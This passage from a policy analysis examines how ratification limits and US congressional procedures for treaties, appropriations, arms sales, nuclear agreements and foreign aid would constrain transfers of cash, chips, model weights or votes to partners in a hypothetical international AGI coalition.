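If no legislature will approve more than 2 units, each member of a three-country coalition gets 11, but one that leaves gets 11.5, because the other two stay at the ceiling rather than cutting back. The coalition shrinks to two. A limit that rises with membership can have the opposite effect. If legislatures will approve half of what would be best for the coalition as a whole, six countries can form a stable agreement. Each removes 3 units and gets 17.5, but would get only 17 if it left. A modest treaty can therefore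 attract more members and achieve more in total, provided that each legislature will do more when other countries do more.

*Domestic politics and the formation of international environmental agreements*, by Marchiori, Dietz and Tavoni, adds business and other lobbies to a model of this kind. A powerful business lobby can make a government more willing to sign, because membership strengthens the government's position when it later bargains with the lobby over emissions. The result changes radically if the lobbies can also influence the decision to join. By analogy, an AI company's lobbying could affect membership in an AGI coalition quite differently depending on whether the company opposes its government's entry or accepts entry and lobbies over how many chips to share.

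Unlike a clean-air treaty, an AGI coalition could keep outsiders from using its product. If only members benefited in the example, a country would get 0.5 alone and 8 in a coalition of four, and all ten countries would want to join. Exclusion therefore lowers the transfers partners need, so more of those transfers fit under a given ratification limit. But the leader has less reason to admit everyone, because a new member's share of profits or scarce chips comes out of the other members' shares, whereas clean air is not used up when another country breathes it.

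If the coalition prevented a dangerous race or a catastrophic accident, countries outside it that had contributed nothing would be safer too. This matters most for proposals like O'Keefe's, in which partners receive benefits in return for restraint. A country might prefer to let others show restraint while it developed its own models, and the coalition would then have to offer it more to join.

### Buying consent at home

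A leader whose limit is too low can try to raise it. Mayer (1992), in *Managing domestic differences in international negotiations*, argues that the toughest bargaining is often within countries, because even an agreement in the national interest makes some groups worse off, and those groups may be able to block it. If the government can link the agreement to other issues, the groups that gain can compensate those that lose. In the Tokyo Round trade talks, for instance, a European official arranged benefits for French prune growers equal to what they would lose from concessions to the Americans.

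A leader who cares only about the national share should buy just enough domestic votes to make a deal possible. In the earlier example, a limit of 4 blocked the deal, and the leader would have gained 30 by raising it to 5. The leader could have spent almost that much on votes at home and still come out ahead. Between 5 and 20, however, every further increase in the limit goes to the partner.

Mayer objects to Putnam's focus on the size of the win-set. He thinks its location matters too, and that a small win-set can make agreement easier. If both sides know where a small win-set lies, they have little to gain from further haggling, whereas a large one gives each side more to hold out for.

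Both governments may need to buy domestic consent, and each would prefer the other to pay. A government that would rather pay alone than lose the deal may eventually give in. But if each would rather lose the deal than pay alone, they face a prisoner's dilemma and may both refuse, even though both would gain if both paid. This could easily happen in an AGI coalition if the American government and a partner each had to compensate their own AI companies.

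Winning legislators' consent is harder when they do not trust the president's judgement. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018) studies this problem in nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow. Most senators know less than the president about whether Moscow will comply. A dovish president might want to cut the American arsenal even if Moscow cheated, so senators can't take such a president's support for a treaty as evidence that it is safe.

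In their model, a better-informed senator can vouch for the treaty. Defence specialists in Congress tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues, so this senator may refuse to support cuts that the others would accept. The president can propose smaller cuts, risk defeat with larger ones, or offer the senator something extra, the ratification premium, in return for support.

Senators can judge whether to trust an endorsement the president has bought if they can see how much the president paid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hawk loses 3 by endorsing a treaty if Moscow will comply and 10 if it will cheat. The hawk will then accept a payment of 4 only if the treaty is safe, so other senators who see that payment can infer that Moscow will comply.

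Kreps and colleagues expect the concession to be higher military spending in areas the treaty does not cover, since an unrelated favour would make the endorser less credible. They found that Barack Obama won ratification of New START by agreeing to a major modernisation of nuclear weapons. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, with support from 32 percent of Republicans. George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty had passed by 94 to 0 without comparable concessions. Jimmy Carter came close to trading higher defence spending for ratification of SALT II, but a series of crises made senators more suspicious of the Soviet Union, and the concessions needed to win their support became too large.

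The overall record fits this account but does not prove it. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control treaties since 1945. All nine signed by Republican presidents were eventually ratified, compared with four of the six signed by Democrats, though two of the Republican treaties waited at least fourteen years. The difference in rates is not statistically significant. Comparing individual treaties is more informative, because the model predicts that Democrats will make larger concessions to win ratification even when they succeed. However, the terms of the treaties also differed.

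An American president who seemed eager to share AI technology could face the same distrust. Few legislators could judge whether a partner would keep model weights secure, so a hawkish member of an intelligence or armed services committee might be able to demand more spending on American defence in return for endorsing the transfer. In arms control, the other side might back out if this spending made its own cuts unsafe, but an ally would probably have less reason to object to it.

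The premium also weakens the bargaining advantage of tied hands. A president could use a hawkish endorser to win a concession from the partner, but the endorser can still demand more at home after the deal is signed. Kreps and colleagues expect polarisation to raise the premium further, because opponents gain more from defeating the president. They also expect Democratic presidents to seek agreements that avoid a ratification vote.

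Interest groups can reduce the information problem as well. Milner and Rosendorff (1996), in *Trade Negotiations, Information and Domestic Politics*, found that cooperation is more likely when lobbies inform Congress about a treaty, especially if it would otherwise fail. Chipmakers might help a president this way by telling legislators what a proposed export licence would be worth to American firms.

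### Looking for the effect in real negotiations

European Union treaty conferences are useful for testing the conjecture because governments with different ratification procedures bargain over the same text. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König 2002) studies the conference that produced the Treaty of Amsterdam. It uses data on the positions of all the negotiators and of the national parties that would have to ratify the result, and compares how difficult ratification would be in each of the fifteen member states.

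A study of the Amsterdam Treaty negotiations found that governments dropped half of the issues to make ratification easier. It also found that states with stronger domestic constraints were better at removing issues they found uncomfortable. The treaty came into force in 1999 with little public attention, unlike the earlier Maastricht Treaty, which had run into serious trouble during ratification.

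This gives the conjecture limited support, because removing an unwelcome clause is different from winning a larger share of the gains, and nobody at Amsterdam was deciding how much to pay partners to join. The finding does suggest that if one legislature strongly opposed transferring model weights or votes, negotiators might leave them out of an AGI treaty altogether instead of looking for an amount that would pass.

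The Amsterdam result has other possible explanations. A government that dislikes further integration can block a proposal because it is content with the existing treaty, whatever its parliament thinks. Slapin (2006) therefore measured governments' attitudes to integration as well as their ratification constraints, and noted that earlier studies had not tested the competing explanations against each other. König and Slapin (2004), in *Bringing Parliaments Back In*, also considered the European Parliament, whose informal powers might influence the agenda of a treaty conference.

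Trade talks offer some further support, although the case studies mentioned earlier found little. Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes against the United States to the bargaining power its unusual institutions give its negotiators. But the Union also has a very large market, which would give it leverage under almost any institutions.

An experiment can control for things like market size. Mayer and David Lax ran bargaining experiments in which one side was divided and had to negotiate internally as well as with the other side, which could not see the internal negotiation. Mayer acknowledges that the divided side might have been less able to exploit its internal differences if they had been more visible. Much of the argument in Congress over an AGI coalition would be public. That would help a president who really could not get a larger transfer approved, but it would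 make a bluff easier to detect.

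## Which transfers need whose approval in the United States

The number of legislators who must support a transfer depends on its legal form. A cash payment needs majorities in both houses of Congress, while the Commerce Department can usually license a shipment of chips without a vote. These rules are only partial evidence of where the ratification limits lie, because a transfer that needs no vote can still fail for lack of informal consent, which Putnam also counts as ratification.

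### Three routes to an agreement

The Constitution sets out one way to make an international agreement, the treaty, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties. Congress can instead approve an agreement by statute, as it usually does with large trade agreements. That takes a majority in each house, and the Senate normally needs 60 votes to end debate unless Congress has set up a faster procedure. A president can also make an executive agreement without a new vote in Congress, relying on presidential powers under the Constitution or on an earlier law. The Constitution does not specify which agreements must be treaties, so presidents have some freedom to choose.

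Whichever of these routes is used, the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only through an appropriation made by law, which both houses must pass. The Senate consented to the treaty to buy Alaska from Russia in April 1867, and the United States took possession that October, but the House did not approve the $7.2 million until July 1868. A treaty that promises cash to AGI partners would likewise need two-thirds of the Senate and then a majority of the House.

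Congress appropriates most discretionary money one year at a time. It can commit funds further ahead, but a later Congress can cancel whatever remains unspent, as happened with foreign aid in 2025. A partner that agrees to be paid in ten annual installments therefore relies on several future Congresses.

Presidents can redirect a little money without a new vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) describes a provision of the Foreign Assistance Act that lets a president set aside legal restrictions on up to $250 million of aid funds a year, after consulting the relevant committees. No more than $50 million can go to one country unless it is a victim of active aggression. The full $250 million is 0.025 percent of the $1 trillion that Forethought projects for the largest training run.

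### Why stopping a transfer takes two-thirds

For many transfers other than cash, the president notifies Congress and may proceed unless Congress objects. This protects opponents of a transfer only as far as they can meet the requirements for an objection, which the Supreme Court changed in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Congress had written "legislative vetoes" into many statutes, which let one or both houses cancel an executive decision without the president's signature. The House had used one to overturn a decision that let Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country. The Court ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional. Congressional action with the force of law has to pass both houses and go to the president, whose veto Congress can override only with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

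Two arms sales to Saudi Arabia show the difference between the rules before and after *Chadha*. In 1981, Congress could still block a sale by a resolution of both houses that the president could not veto. The House voted to block Ronald Reagan's sale of AWACS radar aircraft, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 votes to 48 after Reagan made written commitments about how the deal would work. By 1986, Congress had amended the law to comply with *Chadha*, and the president could veto such a resolution. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block a sale of missiles, and the House voted 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution and withdrew the most controversial item, the Stinger missiles. The Senate then fell one vote short of overriding him, so the support of 34 senators was enough for the sale of the other missiles to go ahead. Under the earlier rule, the original votes in the two houses would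 have blocked the sale.

Congress has never blocked an arms sale with a resolution of disapproval, although members have introduced 172 of the older kind and 102 of the newer kind since 1974, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet*. The closest recent attempt came in 2019, when the first Trump administration declared an emergency to speed up 22 transfers to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

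### Winning approval and avoiding disapproval

If every member votes, a president needs 67 senators for a treaty and usually 60 for a statute. To sustain a veto of a resolution of disapproval, the president needs either 34 senators or 146 representatives.

The earlier example of a legislature shows how much this matters. Members' limits on the transfer they would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 24. The table combines these limits with the example in which the leader, A, can gain up to 35 from a deal before any transfer, and its partner, B, needs a transfer of at least 5.

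| What A's government needs | Ratification limit | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds in favour | 8 | 27 | 3 |
| 60 percent in favour | 9.6 | 25.4 | 4.6 |
| A simple majority in favour | 12 | 23 | 7 |
| Just over a third against disapproval | about 16 | 19 | 11 |

The limit doubles between the first row and the last, although legislators' positions are the same in every row. If a rival project raised B's minimum to 13, only the last procedure would allow a deal. But if B would settle for 5, the leader does better under the strictest rule, provided that B believes the leader has to use it. A president who could make a transfer by notification would have trouble convincing a partner that the Senate's two-thirds rule was the obstacle.

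Trump will find it harder to get transfers approved by the Congress that takes office in January 2027 than by the one before it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the parties voted as blocs, Democrats could pass a resolution against a transfer by Trump, but they would need 11 Republican senators and around 30 House Republicans to override his veto. Trump would need 16 Democratic senators to reach 60 votes for a statute and 23 to reach 67 for a treaty. Congress could therefore be able to refuse a cash payment but have almost no power to stop an arms transfer.

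### Both rules in one statute

American law already applies two approval rules to nuclear technology. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the United States can export reactors and nuclear fuel only to countries with which it has a cooperation agreement. The act lists nine criteria for these agreements, including international safeguards, physical security and American consent before the partner enriches the material or passes it on (Kerr and Nikitin, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, 2026). An agreement that meets all the criteria can take effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a law against it. If the president exempts an agreement from any of the criteria, Congress must pass a law approving it before it can take effect.

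This gives presidents a strong reason to stay within the criteria, and every section 123 agreement now in force went through without such an exemption. India could not meet all the criteria, so Congress passed one act in 2006 to exempt cooperation with India from some of them and another in 2008 to approve the agreement. A similar law for AI could let a president send model weights to allies that met security standards written in advance, and require a vote for any exception. Congress would have to agree on the standards, but it would do so before anyone knew which partner would benefit.

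A current agreement with Saudi Arabia shows how little even a longstanding congressional preference can constrain a president. Members of both parties wanted any Saudi deal to include the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access to nuclear sites. Congress wrote a version of that condition into the defence act for fiscal 2020, but allowed a president to proceed without the protocol 90 days after reporting why such a deal would serve American security. The Trump administration sent its report in November 2025 (Arms Control Association, 2026) and submitted the agreement on August 24, 2026.

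In early December, WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that the agreement would take effect after December 14 unless both houses voted to stop it. Congressional aides expected a close vote in the Senate but doubted that opponents could override a veto. Several Republicans had doubts, including Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, who called the idea that the Saudis would use the deal only for peaceful purposes "an adorable thought". If the agreement had needed 60 votes in favour, opposition on this scale would probably have defeated it.

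The timing also helped. Kerr and Nikitin write that the count of days restarts if Congress adjourns its final session before the review ends. Had the administration submitted the agreement about three weeks later, the review might have had to restart under the new Democratic majorities.

### The procedures compared

The table lists the procedure that would probably apply to each kind of transfer. No statute deals with transfers inside an AGI coalition, so the procedure in the nuclear row is a possible template, and those in the last two rows depend heavily on how the coalition is set up.

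| Transfer | Main procedure | Who can block it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Appropriation | A majority of either house, 41 senators by refusing to end debate, or the president by veto (subject to override) | Before each appropriation, usually every year |
| Chips and model weights | Commerce Department licence, where one is required, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The president, through the department, or Congress by passing a law, with two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes it | No set period for Congress, but before export to be effective |
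| Defence technology | Notification under the Arms Export Control Act | The president, or Congress by law, with two-thirds of both houses after a veto | 15 days for close allies and 30 for others, or by ordinary law until delivery |
| Nuclear cooperation | Agreement under section 123 | If it meets the criteria, the president, or Congress by law as above. If exempted, also a majority of either house by refusing approval | 90 days of congressional session |
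| Equity or revenue share in a private company | Foreign investment review, where it applies | The president, on national security grounds | Normally within 15 days after a review of up to 90 days |
| Equity or revenue share in a public project | Statute, and usually an appropriation for payments | As for cash | Before the law passes |
| Votes in an international body | Treaty or statute, in most cases | 34 senators for a treaty, or a majority of either house for a statute | Before the United States joins |

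The Arms Export Control Act requires the president to formally notify Congress only of sales above certain values. For NATO members, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand, the thresholds are $25 million for major defence equipment and $100 million for other defence articles and services. All eight partners in Forethought's Intelsat for AGI belong to this group, so Congress would have 15 days to object to most defence transfers to them. Those days continue to count during a recess, which can pause a nuclear review. The president can also waive the waiting period by declaring an emergency, as administrations did for sales to Ukraine, Israel and several Gulf states between 2022 and 2026.

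Equity is harder to classify because the approval it needs depends on who owns the project. If a partner buys shares in a private AI company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can review the purchase and the president can forbid it, but Congress has no vote. A small stake with no board seat and no access to technical information may not be subject to review. If the government owned the project through a corporation, Congress would have to authorise the corporation and any sale of its shares. Revenue would normally go to the Treasury, so paying partners their share would require an appropriation unless Congress let the project distribute its own earnings.

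If the government supplied all the American capital for Forethought's $1 trillion project, Congress would first have to appropriate about $580 billion. Opponents could use that vote to also attack the shares reserved for other countries.

A partner's vote in a governing body has little effect if nobody has to follow the body's decisions. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts, even though the United States had an international obligation to comply, because neither the treaties involved nor any statute made such judgments domestic law. The Court also held that the president could not make the judgment binding by memorandum. If a coalition's board voted to delay the release of a model, an American company might be free to ignore the decision unless a statute or the treaty itself made it binding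 under domestic law.

### Informal vetoes

The record of failed resolutions understates the influence of Congress. *Arms Sales* describes an informal review in which the State Department tells the foreign affairs committees about a proposed sale 20 to 40 days before formally notifying Congress. If a member places a hold, the department generally does not send the formal notification, although it is free to do so. One well-placed legislator can thus delay a transfer that would take two-thirds of both houses to block by law. Congressional opposition has changed the timing and contents of some sales and may have kept presidents from proposing others.

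Legislators also have more power over a sale when the buyer needs American money. In 2016, a Senate committee declined to advance a resolution against selling eight F-16 fighters to Pakistan, so Pakistan still had permission to buy them. But members objected to subsidising the purchase with American military aid, and the State Department told Pakistan to use its own funds. Without the subsidy, Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired. A similar problem could arise if an AGI partner had permission to buy chips but expected American help to pay for them.

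Through fiscal 2025, Congress also restricted the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia unless the kingdom accepted stricter conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Congress can put such a restriction in an appropriations act that the president needs for other reasons, which makes it harder to veto than a resolution about a single transfer.

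### What a president can grant or refuse alone

Chips are the clearest case of a transfer that a president can approve alone. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. If the executive branch can license that many chips to a rival without a vote in Congress, it can do the same for allies. The pending AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress stop a chip licence by joint resolution, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*.

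Model weights may face even fewer legal obstacles. The AI diffusion rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it. Without the rule, an American developer may need no licence to send weights to most allies. This is probably more because the technology is new than because Congress has decided to share it.

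Congress can move a technology into a stricter category. In 1998, it used the annual defence act to put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. It did not allow the president to move them back until early 2013. A former congressman who voted for the 1998 change now argues, in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), that it led foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts. He was writing to oppose new chip controls, but the effect he describes is plausible, and in an AGI coalition it would give partners better alternatives to the coalition. If Congress classified model weights as munitions, the executive branch would have to notify it of large transfers, and members could place informal holds on them.

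Presidents have more power to refuse transfers than to make them. The executive branch can deny a licence, and the president can decline to submit an agreement to Congress or to ratify a treaty that the Senate has approved. Trump has insisted that the Saudi nuclear agreement will not go ahead unless Saudi Arabia establishes relations with Israel, a condition that is not in the text he sent to Congress. For cash transfers, however, a 1974 law restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has appropriated, though presidents have disputed how far the restriction reaches.

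### What survives a change of president

A later president can end most executive agreements alone and can stop issuing export licences. The next administration dropped the diffusion rule within four months. Treaties are somewhat more secure politically, but presidents have withdrawn from them without asking the Senate, as Jimmy Carter did with the Taiwan defence treaty and George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Congress can try to prevent this by statute. A December 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though nobody has tested it in court.

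A statute lasts until Congress repeals it, but carrying it out still depends on the executive branch and later funding. Under the Saudi agreement, which is meant to last 30 years, each nuclear export will need its own authorisation. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will take effect but argues that the next Congress could use legislation, oversight and budgets to make it difficult to implement.

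Delivery protects a transfer better than any of these legal forms. Congress can stop an arms sale by ordinary law until the buyer has the goods, and a later president can cut off access to a model that runs on American computers. Neither can take back model weights once the partner has a copy. A partner that doubts that the next president will keep the agreement has good reason to ask for weights or chips at the start, even if annual payments would be nominally worth more. American legislators who worry about the next election have reason to prefer transfers they can stop.

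## Votes in Congress on foreign aid and international funds

Cash is the transfer over which Congress has the most control. In *The Political Economy of U.S. Foreign Aid*, Milner and Tingley (2009) call it a standard refrain that no U.S. constituency supports foreign aid. Aid gives taxpayers' money to foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. If no constituency supported aid, the ratification limit for cash would be close to zero.

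Congress has funded foreign aid for decades, and in 2026 it appropriated much more than the president requested. Its voting record is a rough guide to which members might support payments to partners in an AGI coalition, but a much weaker guide to how large those payments could be.

### Which members vote for aid

Milner and Tingley studied votes in the House of Representatives from 1979 to 2003. Their main group contains about 5,100 individual votes by members on amendments whose only effect would have been to raise or cut economic aid in general. One amendment, for example, would have reduced a contribution to the World Bank from $308 million to about $163 million. They grouped votes that also raised other issues separately, along with votes on food aid, votes on military aid and the final votes on the annual aid bill.

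The estimates come from a probit model, which estimates how each characteristic of a member or district changes the probability of a yes vote when the others stay the same. The table gives the change in that probability, in percentage points, when a characteristic rises from its average to one standard deviation above it. Here, a skilled district is one where many people work in managerial and professional jobs, and a Republican district is one where the party's last presidential candidate did well.

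| Type of vote | More skilled district | More Republican district |
|---|---|---|
| General amendments on economic aid | +8.3 | −10.0 |
| Economic aid mixed with other issues | +3.2 | −10.8 |
| Final passage of the annual aid bill | +4.0 | −2.4 |
| Food aid | +1.4 | −2.6 |
| Military aid | −0.5 | +2.7 |

Of the effects smaller than five points, only the one for military aid in Republican districts is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

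Milner and Tingley explain the effect of skills through trade. When a poor country's income rises by a dollar, it spends about 16 cents more on capital-intensive imports, such as machinery, and only 1 cent more on labour-intensive ones. Aid therefore raises demand for what well-equipped American firms and their skilled workers produce, while taxpayers across the country pay for it. This can matter even if voters don't organise, because members try to anticipate what could hurt them at the next election.

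Skilled districts might also support aid because they are more cosmopolitan. Milner and Tingley's result held after they controlled for education and, for a few years, for subscriptions to internationally minded magazines, but they concede that they cannot rule this explanation out. They argue that cosmopolitan voters would favour every kind of aid, yet skilled districts were no more supportive of military aid than other districts. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since cosmopolitan voters might well like development aid and dislike sending weapons.

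A leader looking for votes for a cash transfer could start with Republicans from high-skill districts. Republicans who broke with their party to support economic aid came, on average, from higher-skill districts than those who opposed it. There may be fewer Republicans from such districts now, because college-educated voters have moved towards the Democrats since 2003.

The model gives each vote its own baseline, so its estimates explain why some members were more likely than others to vote yes on the same amendment. They do not show the ratification limit, because the model does not estimate how support would fall as the sum grew.

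### Contributions that buy votes

A contribution to an international fund is closer to what an AGI coalition would need, because the contributor receives votes in return. *Congressional voting on funding the international financial institutions* (Broz, 2008) studies how House members voted on money for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, and the World Bank, which finances development. The Treasury negotiates these contributions, but Congress has final authority over how much the United States commits (Congressional Research Service, *Multilateral Development Banks*).

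When Broz wrote, the United States had just under 17 percent of the votes in the IMF, enough to block major decisions alone because they needed 85 percent. This control helped win domestic support for the contributions. In 1981, a Treasury official, Marc Leland, told Congress that he would be skeptical about supporting institutions run on "one-man, one-vote principles". He pointed out that the United States was the only member with a veto. A president could make the same argument for an AGI coalition like Forethought's, in which the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. Each vote conceded to the partners would weaken that argument, so the limits on how much cash and how many votes the United States can give them probably depend on each other.

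Broz found only five House votes between 1977 and 1998 that dealt solely with this funding. Supporters won four. They lost the other in April 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, when the House voted 222 to 186 against a motion to accept $18 billion for the IMF on terms that a House committee had approved. The defeat delayed the money by another six months. House Speaker Newt Gingrich said that "we're not turning over $18 billion to a French Socialist", meaning the head of the IMF.

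Ideology had the largest effect in Broz's analysis. Republicans who were one standard deviation more conservative than average were 60 percentage points less likely to vote for the funds, and Democrats 32 points less likely. Broz measured ideology with a score based on each member's other votes on the role of government in the economy. The analysis therefore partly uses votes to explain other votes, which may be why the effect is much larger than the 10 points that Milner and Tingley found using the district's vote for president.

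Education had a smaller effect. Increasing the share of college graduates in a district by the same amount raised the probability by 13 points for a Democrat and 9 for a Republican. Among fifty Democrats, 13 points is six or seven votes, which could decide a close vote such as the one in 1993, when an amendment to eliminate $55 million for the World Bank failed by six votes or fewer. Donations from banks that lend abroad were also associated with support for the funds. Broz found no reliable effect from the number of workers in exporting industries or in industries that compete with imports, so jobs in chip exports may not by themselves win over a member.

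The parties moved apart over these two decades. Based on Broz's tallies, about 40 percent of the Republicans who voted in 1977 and 1983 supported the funds, but only 13 percent did in 1993 and 10 percent in 1998. Democratic support rose over the same votes from around 64 percent to 76 and then 85 percent. If an AGI fund divided the parties the same way, a president would have trouble finding 60 votes in the Senate unless one party held nearly that many seats.

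Congress may be more willing to approve a promise that costs nothing at first. By the time of Broz's study, the United States had paid about $98 billion into the international financial institutions since 1945. It had pledged another $97 billion in "callable capital", which it would have to pay only if an institution went bankrupt owing money to its bondholders. Congress had appropriated only about 12 percent of the callable capital. A leader could similarly guarantee a partner's investment in an AGI project instead of funding it, but the partner would have to trust a later Congress to honour the guarantee.

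### How much a president's support is worth

A president who negotiates a transfer will presumably ask Congress to fund it. Whether the president's support helps seems to depend on the kind of transfer. Milner and Tingley's coefficients imply that if a member had an even chance of voting yes, support for the aid from a president of the member's own party would raise that chance to about 85 percent for military aid. For general economic aid, the chance would rise only to 53 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The effect on food aid was in between.

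Broz's evidence suggests that presidents have more influence. Of the 588 members who voted on the international funds more than once, 166 changed their position. Members were more likely to switch to voting in favour when the president belonged to their party. Because the test compares each member's votes over time, lasting differences between members cannot explain the result. But it covers only a few votes, and several took place during financial crises, when a president's appeal may have been unusually persuasive.

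Milner and Tingley later extended their comparison to other tools of foreign policy in their book *Sailing the Water's Edge*. According to a 2015 account of the book from the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, presidents have more control over some of these tools than others. In an interview for *Princeton Alumni Weekly*'s "Faculty Book", Milner said that domestic forces constrain presidents much more on trade agreements, tariffs and economic aid than on the use of military force.

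An American president therefore has reason to present payments to AGI partners as a defence measure. Members of the president's party would be more likely to support them, and they might also appeal to conservative districts that dislike economic aid. But legislators would have to accept that description, which would be easier for a secure data centre on an ally's military base than for a share of the profits.

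### What Congress cut and what the administration withheld

Within weeks of taking office in 2025, the Trump administration began to dismantle the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had managed American economic aid for more than 60 years. It closed the agency that year. Congress had not voted on the dismantling when it began. The administration also tried to avoid spending billions of dollars that Congress had already appropriated. According to KIOS's *Congress passes $50 billion foreign aid bill, despite Trump's cuts in 2025* (2026), the Republican-led Congress largely approved these moves. The form of approval varied for different parts of the money, and Congress did not vote on one part.

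In July 2025, Congress rescinded, or cancelled, about $9 billion in approved spending, roughly $8 billion of it for foreign aid. The bill passed the Senate by 51 votes to 48 and the House by 216 to 213. The 1974 law that restricts the president from withholding appropriated money also exempts rescission bills from the Senate's usual 60-vote requirement. A simple majority in the Senate can therefore approve a president's request to cancel money for a foreign partner, even if appropriating it a few months earlier took 60 votes.

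In late August, the administration asked Congress to cancel another $4.9 billion. The same 1974 law lets a president withhold money for 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers such a request, but the fiscal year ended on September 30, before that period was over. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep about $4 billion frozen in the meantime, so the authority to spend it expired without a vote in Congress.

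A partner promised cash would thus depend on Congress to appropriate the money and not cancel it, and on the administration to spend it. The partner would receive the smaller of two amounts, what Congress leaves available and what the president is willing to spend. The president's limit might not matter at first, because the president who made the deal would want to carry it out, but it could matter a great deal after the next election.

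### The budgets for 2026 and 2027

Congress provided $50 billion for foreign aid in fiscal 2026, which KIOS reported was 16 percent less than in 2025 but far more than Trump had proposed. Only part of this is economic aid, because the total also covers embassy operations and military aid to Israel, Egypt and Taiwan. Congress did not bring USAID back.

The cut was uneven. Congress provided $9.4 billion for global health, about as much as in previous years, but no money for programmes on gender equality or climate change, and it reduced funding for United Nations agencies. Jonathan Katz of the Brookings Institution, a former USAID official, saw "a bit of buyer's remorse" in Congress about the American withdrawal. Max Primorac of the Heritage Foundation, who held senior roles at the agency, thought Congress had appropriated too much. Both expected Congress's dispute with the White House over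 spending to continue.

The House passed the package containing this money by 341 votes to 79, according to Roll Call's *House passes second spending package with more bills in pipeline* (2026). But the package also funded the Treasury and the tax service, and Congress was trying to act before funding for most federal agencies ran out on January 30. Many of the 341 members who voted for it may have cared more about those things than about aid.

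For fiscal 2027, Trump asked for about $35.6 billion for the State Department and foreign aid. In July 2026 the House passed a bill for $47.3 billion, $2.7 billion less than the year before, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 State Department spending bill passed by House* (2026). The vote was 217 to 209. Most Democrats voted no, objecting largely to the cuts. Republican leaders had also arranged for the bill to include new voter identification rules.

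Amendments on particular recipients are more informative than either final vote. Members sponsored these four in 2026, and the House rejected all of them.

| Proposal | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No funds for the United Nations | 136 | 291 | 32 percent |
| No funds for the National Endowment for Democracy, which promotes democracy abroad | 127 | 291 | 30 percent |
| No funds for Israel, including $3.3 billion in military aid | 104 | 314 | 25 percent |
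| No funds for Jordan | 6 | 421 | 1 percent |

Almost a third of the members who voted supported ending payments to the United Nations, but hardly any supported ending payments to Jordan. This suggests that members might approve payments to a named ally more readily than payments to an international body. However, four votes are too few to establish a rule, and the amendment on Israel divided Democrats for reasons specific to that issue.

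The House did approve an amendment to withhold all funding for Nigeria until the State Department certified that the country was acting against violence. The amendment passed by voice vote, without a count. Congress might likewise be more willing to attach conditions to an AGI transfer than to prohibit it. For example, it could require officials to certify the security of a partner's data centres before each payment.

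The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the 2027 bill on November 16, more than six weeks into the fiscal year. The House and Senate still had to agree on a final text. If they did not agree by January, the work would pass to a new Congress with Democratic majorities. The committee's bill has $9.7 billion for global health programmes and the House bill has $8.8 billion, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

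The Senate text is also meant to limit the president's freedom to withhold money. It requires the State Department to make available "not less than" the amounts listed in an accompanying table and to report its spending every quarter. The department must also pay the American contribution in quarterly installments to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. An AGI partner would want similar terms, but these would not prevent Congress from cancelling the money later.

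### What the votes leave out

Some requests never come to a vote because presidents expect to lose, and others are reduced to make approval more likely. Broz cites a review of the IMF's finances in the late 1970s in which negotiators reduced the planned increase in members' contributions to speed up approval by Congress. Four of the twelve reviews between 1950 and 2003 produced no increase, all when the House was relatively conservative. That pattern could have other causes, such as the IMF not needing more money. But if governments adjust their requests to what they think Congress will accept, a long list of approvals partly shows that they judged this correctly.

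Between 1977 and the time of Broz's study, Congress authorised at least fifteen increases in funding for the IMF and the World Bank, most of them as part of larger bills. Broz left out the votes on those larger bills because nobody can tell which part of a large bill a member was voting for. The five votes he studied may be unusual, since three took place during financial crises. A president, however, can use larger bills to get money approved. A payment to AGI partners inside a bill that keeps the government open could pass even if it would lose on its own, and its opponents would need a majority for an amendment to remove it.

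Both studies cover only the House. The Senate has its own rules and gives every state two votes regardless of population, so the member whose support decides the outcome there could have quite different views.

The sums in these votes, such as the $55 million for the World Bank that some members supported in 1993, are also much smaller than an AGI project might need. The $580 billion that Congress might have to appropriate for Forethought's project would equal more than eleven years of foreign aid at the 2026 level. Even the $58 billion gap between the American shares of the capital and of the equity is more than Congress provided for all foreign aid that year.

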